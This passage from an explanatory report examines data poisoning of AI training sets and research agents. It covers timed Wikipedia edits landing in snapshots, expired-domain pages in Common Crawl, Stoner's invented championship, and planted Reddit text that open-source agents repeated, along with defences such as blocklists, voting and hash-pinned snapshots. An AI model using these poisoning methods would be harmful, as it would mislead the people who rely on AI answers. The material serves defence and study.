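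The records show how long ordinary edits lasted before someone undid them, but an attacker's edits may last for more or less time. An obvious burst of vandalism might prompt a faster response than usual, while a small change to a date or a dose might last far longer. If nobody undid the change, it would not appear in the reversion data at all. The method may also underestimate reversion times, because it attributes each reversion to the latest edit when the harmful one may have come earlier. For the other languages, the phrases used to identify reversions mostly catch automated ones, which are probably faster than those made by people.

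The capture rates could also be too high, because the researchers chose *a* after seeing which value worked best, while a real attacker would have to choose it beforehand. They don't consider this a major limitation, since an attacker could learn a good value from earlier snapshots. The study provides strong evidence that copying times were predictable in 2022. Its capture rates are rougher estimates, and they are weak evidence of how an attacker would fare if Wikipedia were actively trying to stop them.

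### Copying articles in a random order

The prediction works only because workers copy articles in the same order each time. Carlini and colleagues suggest shuffling the order, so that an attacker can't tell whether an article will come near the start of the run or near the end. If an edit stands for Δ hours and the run takes *T* hours, the chance that a worker reaches the article while the edit is there is about Δ/*T*. With the mean reversion time of 2.5 hours and a run of 24 hours, the protected share is

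1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

or about 90% (the paper prints 89.5%, a trivial difference).

This assumes every edit lasts exactly 2.5 hours. Protection appears somewhat weaker based on the percentages in the table. If 32% of edits last more than an hour and 10% last more than a day, an edit made at the start of a 24-hour run would stand for an average of 2.6 to 7.8 hours of the run. Random order would then protect 67% to 89% of articles. A smooth curve through the percentages gives an average of about four hours, which means roughly 83% of articles would be protected.

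Random order would leave 10% or more of articles exposed, which is best compared with the 32% of edits that would survive if the attacker made them an hour early. On that basis, random order would cut the capture rate by about half to two-thirds. It would also stop an attacker from gaining anything by predicting the time more precisely. The study's 6.5% capture rate without random order is not comparable, because it comes from a formula that assumes the worst for the attacker at every step.

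The protection is weaker if an attacker uses several accounts to keep restoring a false statement. It is also weaker for neglected articles and for languages with few moderators, where bad edits last longer. Curators could instead delay the snapshot and apply later reversions to it (see the later section on edit histories).

### How Wikimedia makes its snapshots now

Wikimedia has changed how it publishes snapshots since the study. In January 2026, it decided to publish a new set of files, MediaWiki Content File Exports, alongside the old dumps, and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia, 2026). (MediaWiki is the software that runs Wikipedia.) The mid-month snapshot stopped before Wikimedia announced the change, and one user complained that this broke their workflow.

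Attackers now have fewer snapshots to target, but a false edit that gets into one stays in the newest available copy for about a month, up from about two weeks.

The new exports work differently from the system that Carlini and colleagues studied. Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes programs that read pages from large internal tables, which Wikimedia builds separately from the wikis' own databases. One table holds the current revision of every page on every Wikimedia site, and Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* says it is updated once a day. Wikimedia says that a related table, which holds each page's full history, receives new edits hourly and that a daily check corrects any discrepancies.

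The 2022 prediction method probably fails on these exports, because an article's number no longer determines when a program copies its text from the live encyclopedia. The weakness may well remain, though, because a false edit that is on the page when the table updates will be in the snapshot if the export uses that version. Pages in the same table might also share almost the same cut-off time, so an attacker would not have to estimate a separate time for each article.

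The new exports' vulnerability to timed edits depends on when they fix the revision of each page, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of that. Wikimedia made the change to simplify the code and make exports more reliable, so any protection against timed edits would be a side effect.

Full-history files contain every revision up to the cut-off, so their users can see both a harmful change and its reversal if an editor undid it before then. A file of current revisions contains only the text present at the cut-off, with no sign that it was added ten minutes earlier. Model builders usually want the current text, which is much smaller and far less repetitive.

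The old system is also still available. When one user told Wikimedia that several of their programs depend on an old file containing the current text of all articles, an engineer there replied that there was no plan to remove it. By August 2026, Wikimedia had marked the old text dumps as deprecated on its download page and directed people to the new exports, but it still offered both. The long-term aim in Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* is to switch off the old text export.

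MediaWiki's published code shows that the old dump software can still divide a wiki by page number. The software makes a dump in two passes, first listing the revisions to include and then adding their text. An edit listed in the first pass can therefore appear in the dump even if someone undoes it before the second. Unless Wikimedia has changed the order in which it processes pages, the old article file probably has much the same weakness as in 2022.

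Its timing may be less regular, however. In September 2025, Wikimedia users reported that a run for English Wikipedia seemed to have crashed partway through. The prediction formula assumes that each run proceeds at about the same speed as the last, so an interruption would make its estimates much worse. This would make edits harder to time only in the months when a run was interrupted.

Wikimedia also supplies snapshots through Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial service for companies that use a lot of its data. Anyone with a free account can download an Enterprise copy of a whole wiki, updated once a month on a fixed day, according to its *Snapshot API*. Paying customers can get a new copy up to once a day.

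Daily snapshots give an attacker about 30 times as many chances as monthly ones to get an edit into some copy. But a customer who replaces the old copy each day would lose the false text within a day of its removal from Wikipedia, as long as the next snapshot was clean. A company that trains a model on one of these snapshots doesn't benefit this way, because the model has already learned from that day's text. For training, checking the snapshot carefully matters more than getting newer ones.

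### Common Crawl and search engines

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, is another major source of training data. It makes a new collection roughly once a month. Its crawl in September and October 2022 took about two weeks and covered 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains. About 1.3 billion of the page addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. Carlini and colleagues offer a method for predicting when a Wikipedia snapshot will capture a particular page, but they don't offer one for predicting when Common Crawl will visit a page.

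Common Crawl has no moderators to remove false text, so someone who buys an expired domain can put up a page and wait for the next crawl, without having to time an edit. The new owner can also add links to more pages, which the crawler may follow and collect. This is closer to split-view poisoning than to frontrunning, since it depends on keeping control of an address for weeks.

Waiting for the crawler does not always work. It seemed to give lower priority to domains that had failed to respond in several crawls in a row, so an attacker would do better with a domain that had expired recently. One of the expired domains the researchers bought accounted for more than 90% of the crawler's recorded visits, while some others received relatively little traffic over three years. The researchers' servers deliberately returned errors, which may have discouraged further visits.

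Common Crawl is so large that a little false text makes up a negligible share of it, but datasets extracted from it can be tiny. The researchers calculated that one megabyte of added text would make up 0.00000025% of Common Crawl. If the same text got through the filters for CC-100, a multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl, it could make up 0.0012% of the English part or 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. As with Wikipedia, the danger is greatest in languages with little text online.

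The method for timing edits to Wikipedia's snapshots would not transfer directly to the stored copies behind search snippets, because search engines do not publish a timetable for each page or a record of which edits each copy included. A website's owner can check the server log to see when a search engine's crawler usually comes, or use cloaking to show it a different page whenever it arrives, but an ordinary Wikipedia editor cannot see Wikipedia's server logs. The editor could make a false edit and search for the article every few minutes to see whether the text had appeared, but this would reveal the crawler's visit only after it had happened.

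## Edits read by live research agents, and why many agents repeat the same error

To get a false statement into a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker has to guess when a program will copy the article. An agent that opens the live article is easier to mislead, because the false edit only has to be there when someone asks a question.

### How often a live reader meets a bad revision

Let λ be the number of harmful edits an article gets per hour and *m* the average time, in hours, before someone undoes one. Over *H* hours the article gets about λ*H* harmful edits, which together stand for λ*Hm* hours. Dividing by *H* gives the share of the time that the article contains a harmful edit. That share is also the chance that an agent sees one if it reads the article at a random moment:

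exposure ≈ λ*m*

The formula slightly overestimates the figure when harmful edits overlap. If the edits arrive at random and independently, the exact figure is 1 − e^(−λ*m*), which is almost the same when λ*m* is small.

Suppose an article gets one harmful edit a month. At the mean reversion time of 2.5 hours from the previous section, the article is wrong for 30 hours a year, an exposure of 0.34%. Using the median of five minutes would give one hour a year, or 0.011%, which is 30 times too low. The mean is the right choice because a random read is more likely to fall within a long-lived edit than a short one.

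One neglected edit can outweigh all the others. If 11 of the year's 12 harmful edits last five minutes each and the twelfth lasts 30 days, the exposure rises to 8.2%, and the 11 short edits account for only about 0.1% of that exposure. An attacker therefore gains more from one plausible change to a quiet article than from dozens of changes that editors undo at once. (The later section on edit histories covers hoaxes that lasted for years, and rules that make an agent wait before it uses a new revision.)

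Real reads are not random, because a news event can bring vandals and readers to the same article in the same hour. This makes the true exposure higher than the formula's estimate, but the event also brings more editors, who may undo the damage faster.

### A champion with one source

Ron Stoner, a security engineer, tested a live Wikipedia edit by inventing a world championship title for himself. He registered a domain named after 6 nimmt!, a German card game from 1994, for about $12. He posted a press release there, written by a language model, claiming he had won the game's world championship in Munich in January 2025. He added a paragraph about the championship to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the press release. The work took about 20 minutes.

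When Stoner asked a few chatbots who the world champion was, they named him. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple* (2026) covered the experiment in late April 2026. By Stoner's account, the edit had stood since early 2025, and someone removed it within minutes after he published the story. If his dates are right, the edit lasted more than a year and gave random readers as much exposure as 100,000 five-minute edits.

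The trick is a form of *circular sourcing*, in which two sources seem to confirm each other but one just repeats the other. Stoner wrote both the Wikipedia claim and the press release cited in its footnote, so a reader who follows the footnote finds a source that agrees.

An agent that counts sources without checking where they got their information will be far too confident. Suppose it gives a claim a 10% chance of being true before it reads anything, and a source is nine times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One such source raises the chance to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. If the second source only copies the first, the chance should stay at 50%. Stoner suggests treating similar wording in two sources as a sign that one copied the other.

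An allowlist would only partly have helped. If it included Wikipedia, it would have blocked the press release but not the false paragraph. The agent would then have had one source instead of two, but it could not have opened the footnote to see how weak the evidence was.

Stoner picked the game because he believed it had no world championship, so no true answer would compete with his. He seems to have been mistaken. In a February press release, *Kartenspielfans aufgepasst!* (2024), the game's publisher, AMIGO, said it would invite the German champion to a world championship in Stuttgart that November. In a later catalogue, AMIGO (2024) called it the first world championship for 6 nimmt!. If the event took place, there was a real champion when Stoner claimed the title, and the chatbots named the wrong person. But news of the tournament may have been hard to find, especially in English, so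 the test is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle a false claim that many pages contradict.

Stoner's test was also very small, with one question and a few chatbots. Stoner did not try the website without the Wikipedia edit, and the website alone might have been enough. In *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a Hacker News thread about the experiment started by the user SEJeff, Willison recalled naming a whale "Teresa T" in September 2024 using only a blog post and a video caption. For a few weeks, chatbots with search gave that name to anyone who asked about the whale in Half Moon Bay's harbour. The Wikipedia edit would matter most for an agent that can read Wikipedia but not an unknown person's website.

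Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, a larger experiment, tested agents on questions that did have true answers. Researchers wrote a false document for each of 641 hard questions that need several searches to answer, then gave the questions to two AI agents running on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When the researchers put the false document straight into the search results, the agents gave exactly the false answer about 80% of the time. They also searched less and reported more confidence than agents that had seen only clean documents.

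The researchers then hid the false documents among more than 100,000 clean ones and let the agents search for themselves. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. It had seldom found the correct answer even with clean documents, so it rarely had one to compare with the false answer. A stronger agent with easier questions would probably give the planted answer less often.

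### The same few pages, however the user asks

Salesforce's researchers added whole documents to a private collection. On the open web, an attacker who publishes a new page can't be sure that any agent will find it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines an attack that avoids this problem by adding text to a page that agents already read.

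The three Cornell Tech researchers tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three agents got Google search results through the same service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The test had 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, finding brunch in Detroit, choosing antivirus software and buying cryptocurrency. The researchers chose topics where people often seek advice from other users and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

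For each page *u*, the researchers calculated its *recurrence*, the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieved that page:

ρ(*u*) = (questions for which the agent retrieved *u*) / (all questions on the topic)

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1. A page with high recurrence can still have no influence, since the agent may ignore it.

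Each agent retrieved at least one page of user-generated content for two or more questions on at least ten of the 11 topics. STORM, which retrieved the most pages overall, had 163 such pages, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. However, the 176 questions were 16 basic questions, each worded 11 ways, so the counts mainly show that an attacker doesn't need to guess how a user will phrase a question. They are weaker evidence that one page can affect many different questions.

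### What the agents did with added text

Zhang and colleagues placed software between each agent and its search results, and posted nothing on the live web. The software changed a chosen page only when an agent's search returned it, adding text that promoted a restaurant, app or other product that did not exist. The text always went at the end of the page, which is the worst place for an attacker because agents often cut long pages short.

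The researchers recorded three outcomes for each run. *Exposure* means that the agent retrieved a changed page and received the added text. *Citation* means that its report cited a changed page. *Mention* means that the report contained the invented name. A report can cite the page without mentioning the name, for instance by using something else from the same discussion. No report mentioned an invented name without exposure, so

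chance of a mention = chance of exposure × chance of a mention after exposure

In the main test, the software added about 13 words to a search snippet of about 25 words. For each agent and topic, it changed the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. In another test, it added about 130 words to each of three full Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long.

| Test | Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
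|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| | Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| | Mention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| | Mention after exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Three full threads | Exposure | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| | Citation | 35.7% | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| | Mention | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
| | Mention after exposure | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

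According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the added text in the snippet test, but in the results that range is the rate of mentions after exposure. The abstract also gives a citation rate of 30–53% for changing a whole subreddit (a Reddit discussion board), but those figures are the rates of mentions after exposure from the three full threads. The share of all reports that mentioned the invented name is lower, at about 22–37% in the snippet test and 18–31% with full threads. Triedman gave a similar success rate of roughly 20–40% in an interview with Indicator, a publication about digital investigations.

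Changing more pages usually helped the attacker. When the attacker changed the snippets of three pages instead of one, mentions rose to 40.9% of all reports for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. The three-page test is also a fairer comparison with the full threads, which changed three pages too. Mentions after exposure were 9 to 12 percentage points lower with full threads. Reading the whole page therefore diluted the added text, but the agents still often repeated it, even though it made up less than 4% of everything they retrieved.

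The agent's design made a difference. Co-STORM put every snippet it retrieved into its *knowledge base*, the notes it used to write its report, so it cited a changed page every time it retrieved one. OmniThink kept only the passages most similar to the topic of each section, which removed some of the added text.

After exposure, STORM mentioned an invented roadside assistance company every time but never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model discounts claims about an unknown currency more than claims about an unknown towing service. There were so few questions on each topic that chance could explain part of the difference.

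These rates assume that the false text is on the page. An attacker must also keep it there, and the researchers did not measure how long moderators would let it stand. The exposure formula from the start of this section can account for this. If a page contains a harmful edit 8.2% of the time, and an agent mentions the false claim in 30.7% of the reports it writes while the edit is there, as Co-STORM did, about 2.5% of all its reports will contain the claim. If the page contains the edit 0.34% of the time, about 0.1% will. Both figures are rough because they combine reversion times from Wikipedia with an agent's response to text added mostly to Reddit.

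### Mostly Reddit, and mostly shopping

User-generated content made up between 16.7% and 23.4% of the pages the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of it for each agent. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora, which the researchers counted together, made up at most 1.6% of the pages any agent retrieved. The study is therefore good evidence about Reddit but provides little evidence about edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia editors can remove a sentence from an article entirely, while a false comment on Reddit usually sits among other people's comments. Agents would presumably use Wikipedia much more for questions about history or science than for questions about brunch.

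After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of subreddits about supplements reported that people were already posting there to influence AI answers. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* gives an example from the biohackers subreddit. Someone who appeared to be an ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. Once the thread had replies, the person edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the post, eventually deleted the thread.

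Zhang and colleagues responded with a further test, in which they tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. They used 460 questions about supplements adapted from Reddit posts, most of which concerned substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. The agent received the added text for 99 questions (21.5%), cited a changed page in 97 cases and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10%).

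That rate is lower than in the main test because these questions were more varied and led to the same pages less often, but it is still worrying for medical advice. On the more ordinary questions about weight-loss and muscle-building supplements, the agents retrieved hardly any recurring pages of user-generated content, perhaps because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. The danger therefore seems greatest for treatments that official sources don't cover.

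### What the study could not test on commercial products

The researchers could not intercept the pages that OpenAI's and Google's research agents fetch, because the companies' own servers do the fetching. Testing these products would have meant putting false text on the public web, which the researchers considered unethical. Instead, they ran the 176 unaltered questions through both products and looked at the citations.

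Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated content in 623 of its 5,157 citations, or 12.1%. One YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract appeared in its answers to 19 questions. OpenAI's agent cited user-generated content in only three of its 748 citations, but it may have retrieved more of this content without citing it, so an attacker might still be able to influence it.

These citations don't show how often either product would repeat a planted claim. Both run on different models from the open-source agents. A more capable model than GPT-4o-mini might notice that only one Reddit comment had ever mentioned a restaurant, but it might not, because people often recommend little-known restaurants on Reddit.

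### Blocking sources and filtering text

An agent that never reads user-generated content can't repeat false text from it. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, for Co-STORM and ran all 176 questions again. Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9.

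A language model scored the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of variety among the sources fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is tiny. The researchers caution that the scores depend largely on how well the model writes and may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is a reasonable worry for someone asking how to cancel a contract. A health agent limited to public agencies and journals would probably lose very little by blocking Reddit.

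A fixed blocklist also misses smaller forums that anyone can write on, as well as journals or newspapers whose domains have changed hands.

A filter could instead examine each piece of text before the agent uses it. Using a language model to check only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every retrieved page would add 33–61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many false texts such a check would catch. They tested statistical detectors that need less computation on 300 snippets with added text and 300 genuine ones. These detectors flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, since some older attacks used strings of garbled words.

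The detectors performed poorly. Given one altered snippet and one genuine snippet, the best detector would tell them apart about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The altered snippets were also less surprising than the genuine ones, because a language model had written the added text and ordinary Reddit users write less smoothly. A filter set up in the usual way, to remove surprising text, would have removed real comments and kept the advertising.

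A better filter would still have to separate honest recommendations from planted ones. Zhang told 404 Media that a planted comment and a real user's comment are hard to tell apart. Removing every comment that praises a product would make these sites much less useful for such questions. Reddit told the outlet that it has been detecting manipulation for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

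The researchers also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each successfully altered report with the clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857 for the altered-clean pairs and 0.723 for the clean pairs. This is unsurprising because the attack changed only a sentence or two. Comparing two clean reports on the *same* question would have been a stricter test. But a developer usually has no clean report to compare with, and the agent may read the same altered page if it is run again.

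### Five agents and one corrupted page

If one agent can be wrong, a developer may think of asking several and taking the majority answer. This works well when their errors are independent. Suppose each of five agents has a 10% chance of giving a particular wrong answer. The majority is wrong if three or more of them give it, and the chance of that is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

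or about 0.9%. The vote has made a wrong answer about 12 times less likely.

Now suppose that all five read the same Wikipedia article, which has a 10% chance of containing a false statement, and that they all repeat whatever it contains. Each agent still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but they are all wrong at the same time, so the majority is also wrong in 10% of cases and the vote is no more reliable than a single agent. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which many systems fail at once because they depend on the same faulty part.

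Agreement between the agents is also much weaker evidence than it looks. If their errors were independent, all five would give the wrong answer in only one of 100,000 cases, so a user could be very confident in a unanimous answer. But when they all depend on one page, they agree every time, including the 10% of cases in which they are wrong, so disagreement never warns the user of an error.

Most real cases will fall between fully shared and fully independent errors. If all five agents depend on the same page for half of the questions and make independent errors on the rest, the majority will be wrong on about 5.4% of all questions. Partial overlap therefore removes much of the benefit of voting.

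Agents also differ in what they do with a corrupted page. In the snippet test, Co-STORM mentioned the invented name in 30.7% of its reports. If each run independently had that chance, a majority vote across five runs of the same question would include the name about 17% of the time. If some questions always produced the name and others never did, voting would leave the figure at 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test voting, so its actual effect is unknown. With independent runs, all five reports would mention the name only about 0.3% of the time, so a person who read them all could usually notice a difference. If the outcome depended only on the question, either all five reports would mention the name or none would, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

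Different agents can draw on the same sources. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages of user-generated content, about a fifth of the 181 on their combined list. STORM and OmniThink shared 23. All three used the same search service, so agents with different search engines might overlap less. Agents that run on the same language model may also make the same mistake about a page.

An allowlist keeps out thousands of unreliable sites, but it can make the problem worse by sending every agent that uses it to the same few trusted ones. A list of ten domains may contain only one page that answers an unusual question. Short lists are easier to recheck, as the first section explained, but they also increase the chance that every answer depends on one page, so a developer has to weigh the two. Developers can reduce that dependence by adding a source that got its information independently, but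 not by adding more agents.

### Copies that outlast the correction

A *cache* is a temporary copy of a page that software reuses instead of fetching the page again. Search engines store similar copies, so an agent that relies on search snippets may miss a false edit that lasts only a few minutes. But if the search engine copied the page during those minutes, the agent may keep reading the false text after editors have removed it.

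Suppose a false edit stands for 20 minutes and a cache makes a new copy of the article once a day, at a time the attacker can't predict. The chance that the cache copies the false edit is 20/1,440, or about 1.4%. If it does, everyone who uses the cache reads the false text for the next 24 hours. On average, that comes to

0.0139 × 24 hours ≈ 20 minutes

which is exactly how long the edit stood on the live page. A cache with unpredictable timing therefore doesn't raise the average exposure. It turns frequent short errors into rare long ones, and every agent that uses the cache gets the same error at the same time. If the attacker can predict the copying time, as Carlini and colleagues could with Wikipedia's snapshots, the average exposure rises as well.

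The agent's own notes can have a similar effect. Co-STORM has AI agents discuss a question over several turns. If one of them cites the false text once, it stays in the knowledge base and can reach the final report, even if someone corrects the page while the agents are still working. If a company kept such notes for later tasks, the error could affect reports on other questions weeks afterwards.

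Reports that cite other reports can prolong an error further. In a hypothetical case, an agent reads a wrong drug dose in Wikipedia on Monday, and a company publishes the agent's report on its website. Editors correct the article on Tuesday. On Wednesday another agent finds the company's report and repeats the dose in its own report. Someone then puts the dose back into Wikipedia and cites the new report. The article now seems to have a source, but that source depends on an old version of the article. This is Stoner's circle without any intent to deceive. Zhang and colleagues mention accounts of AI agents already contributing to both Wikipedia and Reddit, so an agent could complete the circle without a person's help.

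A simple model shows how quickly the copies can add up. Suppose each false report leads on average to *r* further ones before someone corrects it. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, one false report leads to an average total of two. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or more it grows without limit. These values are only illustrations, but they show why it helps to stop agents from treating another agent's report as a new source. An agent that traced the dose to its origin would find that all the reports came from one Wikipedia revision. It would need a record of which revision each report used, which a link to the article's ordinary address doesn't provide.

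## Pinning sources to a fixed snapshot

In *snapshot pinning*, an agent reads one fixed, identified version of a source instead of whatever the address now serves. If the developer of the health agent had pinned the CDC's page on vaccines and autism in October 2025, the agent would still have had the October text in December. The developer's software could also have detected that the live page had changed. Pinning protects the agent from changes made between t0, when someone vets a source, and t1, when the agent reads it. But it can't correct a page that was already wrong at t0, and the developer has to trust whoever stores the copy.

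### Three ways to pin a page

Developers can pin a source most dependably by saving a copy of the page and computing its *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To check the copy later, software computes the hash again and compares the two.

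For Wikipedia, the developer can use a permanent link, which contains the number of one revision. Later edits create new revisions, so they don't change the text behind the link. The agent only has to check that it received the revision it requested. The displayed page can still change slightly, because Wikipedia's software fills in the current versions of images and templates (blocks of text that many articles share). Administrators can also hide a revision, which breaks the link. Saving the revision's text with a hash solves both problems.

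The third way is to link to a dated copy in a public web archive. The largest is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the Wayback Machine holds more than one trillion pages. Each copy's address contains the date and time of capture as 14 digits, so 20000229123340 means 12:33:40 on February 29, 2000.

An agent should check that a snapshot's date matches the one it requested. When someone follows a link to a page that the Wayback Machine didn't capture on that date, it substitutes the closest capture it has. If it has none, it may fetch the page from the live web, according to the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*. An agent that ignores the date could therefore read this year's page and believe it dates from 2019.

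### One fetch with a pinned page

Suppose the health agent's developer pins the CDC page on October 15, 2025, by saving a copy with a hash.

1. The software saves the page, and a reviewer reads the saved copy. Reading the page in a browser instead would not rule out cloaking.
2. The software computes the hash of the copy and stores it with the address, the date and the reviewer's name. It keeps this record where the agent can't change it.
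3. In December a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the agent tries to open the CDC page. The software fetches the live page and computes its hash.
4. If the two hashes match, the agent reads the page.
5. If they differ, the software withholds the live text. It gives the agent the October copy, labelled with its date, and asks the reviewer to look at what has changed.

In this case the hashes would have stopped matching on November 19, when the CDC rewrote the page. The agent would have answered from the October text, and the reviewer would have seen the new claim about autism. If the developer had kept the hash but no copy of the page, the software would have had to drop it, and the agent should have told the parent that one of its usual sources was unavailable.

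A simpler design skips the live fetch and always reads the saved copy. It's faster and works even when the site is down, but nobody finds out if the page has changed.

With *x*(*t*) again as the content served at time *t*, and *H* as the hash function, the check guarantees that

if *H*(*x*(t1)) = *H*(*x*(t0)), then *x*(t1) = *x*(t0)

for all practical purposes. The agent gets what the developer pinned. Whether the pinned text is true is a separate matter, and so is whether it is still the best available. If the October page had contained an error and the CDC had corrected it in November, the software would have withheld the correction in exactly the same way.

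The guarantee also depends on the stored hash, because someone who can replace both the copy and its hash can make any text pass. Carlini and colleagues assume that whoever publishes a list of hashes is honest and gives everyone the same list. To reduce this reliance on trust, they suggest recording the lists in public logs, similar to those for website certificates, so that outsiders could notice if one user received a different list.

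### What strict matching throws away

Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning. The curator publishes a hash alongside each image's address, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. To find out how much good data this would discard, they used the original 2018 images from the CC-3M dataset.

Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict hash check would have rejected 62% of the images still online and left the user with a third of the original dataset.

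Nearly all of that loss was probably unnecessary, because any cropping, resizing or re-encoding changes an image's hash, and the researchers had found only one domain in CC-3M whose new owner had replaced the images.

If the images changed at a steady rate over the five years, about 18% of those still online changed each year. At that rate, a developer with 50 pinned pages would have to review about nine of them in the first year. Web pages probably change far more often than single images, because they carry advertisements, dates and links to other stories. A hash check on the whole page might fail every day. Hashing only the main text would avoid most of these false alarms, but the software would miss a change to a picture, such as a chart of drug doses.

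A *perceptual hash* gives similar values to images that look alike, so a resized photo still passes. But an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash is close enough to the original's to pass too. Carlini and colleagues concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attacks.

Loose matching seems even less suitable for text. Suppose the software accepts any page that is at least 99% the same as the pinned one. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character to a page of perhaps 6,000, so the altered page is more than 99.9% the same and passes. Software that only counts characters can't distinguish a change that matters to the reader from one that doesn't.

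The six datasets that adopted hashes after the researchers' warning were CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but most people who downloaded the datasets probably never checked them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, the researchers found only one that could check the hashes. They have since added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the requests to the domains they bought. An allowlist's developer could make the same mistake by storing hashes that no program checks.

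### Pinning an error, or missing a correction

Pinning a source during an attack preserves the attacker's changes. For example, anyone who pinned the Wikipedia article while it included Ron Stoner's invented card-game championship would still have the false paragraph after editors removed it.

A Wikipedia article that gets one harmful edit a month contains such an edit 0.34% of the time, according to the earlier estimate. If a developer pins 50 articles like this at random moments without reading them, the chance that at least one pin contains a harmful edit is 1 − (1 − 0.0034)^50, or about 16%. Every agent that uses that pin gets the false text until someone replaces the pin. Careful reading will catch some of these edits, and the next section explains how a page's history can help developers choose which revision to pin.

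Pinned pages also go out of date. Let μ be the number of important corrections a page gets per year, and suppose that the developer renews the pin every *R* years. If corrections arrive at random, the share of the time for which the pinned copy lacks one is

1 − (1 − e^(−μ*R*)) / (μ*R*)

which is roughly μ*R*/2 when corrections are rare.

If a page of drug warnings gets an important correction every two years, an agent that renews its snapshot yearly would be reading an outdated warning 21% of the time. Monthly renewal would reduce this to about 2%, and daily renewal to less than 0.1%. Historians might correct an article that gives the date of a treaty only once in a thousand years, so a snapshot renewed yearly would be outdated only 0.05% of the time. These correction rates are invented, but drug warnings do need correcting more often than treaty dates.

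For the treaty, a pinned copy that someone has checked is better than a live article that is wrong 0.34% of the time. For the drug warning, even a pin renewed monthly would be wrong more often than that, and a drug regulator's page is much harder to vandalise than a Wikipedia article. Missing a new warning could also injure someone. It would be safer for the agent to read the live drug page and use the pin only to detect changes. If the text changes, the agent could show the user both versions with their dates until a reviewer has looked at them.

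### Archived copies that change after capture

A developer who uses a public archive doesn't have to store anything, but a dated copy in an archive can still change. To demonstrate this, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) set up their own small archive and captured a NASA page about carbon dioxide. In August 2017 the archived page gave the level in the atmosphere as 406.31 parts per million, but in October it gave 270.31. A visitor who saw only the second version would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

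Changes like this are possible because a web page is a collection of files. When someone opens an archived page, the archive's software reassembles it from the stored files, but some files may be missing. In *Rewriting History*, a 2017 study of the Wayback Machine, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed that an outsider could sometimes supply the missing files. They found a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page that relied on a file from another company's domain. That domain had since expired, so they bought it and used it to change headlines and pictures in the archived page for everyone who opened it. They turned the demonstration off after confirming that it worked.

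The researchers changed what visitors to the Wayback Machine saw without breaking into it or altering its stored data. A large fraction of the archived pages they measured had at least one weakness that made this possible, but in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could exploit it. Some archived pages still loaded material from the live web. Others needed a file that the archive had no copy of, and an attacker could add one years later. The archive also served many websites' pages under its own address, which removed a barrier that normally stops one site's code from interfering with another's page.

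The Internet Archive responded quickly by telling browsers not to load material from the live web into archived pages and by adding a feature that shows when it captured each part of a page.

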